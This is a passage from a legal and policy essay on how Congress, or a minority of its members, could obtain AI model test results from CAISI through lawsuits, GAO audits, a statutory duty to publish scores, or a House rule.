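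A judge might still doubt that seven members were acting for the House if most of the House opposed their suit. The safest rule would therefore let the majority withdraw its permission to sue. But the minority would then lose this power once it used it to embarrass the majority. Germany's constitution avoids this problem. It gives a quarter of the Bundestag rights over parliamentary investigations, and the majority cannot take those rights away.

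A court might also find permission given in advance too general. The House authorized the suits in *Miers* and *McGahn* after particular witnesses had defied subpoenas, and no court is known to have accepted advance permission for a minority to sue. Even if one did, the House would lack a settled cause of action, which only a statute could secure. Congress could extend the 1978 law on Senate subpoenas to the House and remove its exception for cases in which the executive claims a privilege.

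Congress could act less directly, through GAO, its audit agency. A statute could require GAO to review CAISI's tests every year and give its findings to the committee's chair and ranking member at the same time. The review would not depend on anyone's request, and GAO would prioritize it because it does legally required work first. Congress could also let ranking members see the underlying records, and could remove the President's power to block a GAO suit for AI test results by certifying that disclosure would harm the government.

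A suit by GAO would also rest on an injury to Congress, so a court would not have to treat a member's official work as personal. But a judge dismissed the Comptroller General's suit in *Walker v. Cheney* for lack of standing. Congress has since authorized such suits in advance, and no court is known to have decided whether that gives the Comptroller General standing. A minority would also still depend on the Comptroller General, who might prefer to negotiate with an agency for years rather than sue it.

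### A duty to publish

The option most likely to survive in court is to give everyone the same right to the information, with no special right for legislators. Congress could require CAISI to publish the name of each model it tests, the test date and the unclassified scores, and let anyone sue if it didn't. A member of Congress could then sue as a member of the public, as the voters did in *Akins*. Rao's objection would not apply, because the right would not come from the member's office.

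The plaintiff would still need to show an injury. Under *TransUnion*, a court might ask what difference the missing scores made. A hospital choosing between two models or a researcher studying AI safety could answer easily. A voter might say the scores would help them judge candidates who disagreed about regulating AI, which is close to the argument the Supreme Court accepted in *Akins*.

In June 2026, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports. A statutory duty to publish them would have made the pause unlawful, and a company or researcher who needed the results could have sued. The statute should explicitly allow people to sue, because a deadline alone may not be enough, as the partial release of the Epstein files showed.

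This option is limited to information the public can safely read. Congress could not require CAISI to publish instructions for defeating a model's safeguards, or the details of a cryptographic weakness. But Congress could require CAISI to publish a list of the reports it withholds, with the date and general subject of each. The list would not give a minority member access to the reports, but the member could use it to show colleagues which reports to subpoena.

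A statute could require the scores to be published and also give members confidential access, so that the public would still get the scores if a court dismissed the members' suits. It would need President Trump's signature or two-thirds majorities in both houses, which Democrats will not have. Sponsors could try to attach it to the annual defense authorization bill, which Presidents are reluctant to veto.

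The House can adopt a rule by majority vote, without the Senate or the President. It can do this when it meets in January 2027, when it will also decide whether to renew the order that requires the chair to join any Seven Member Rule request.
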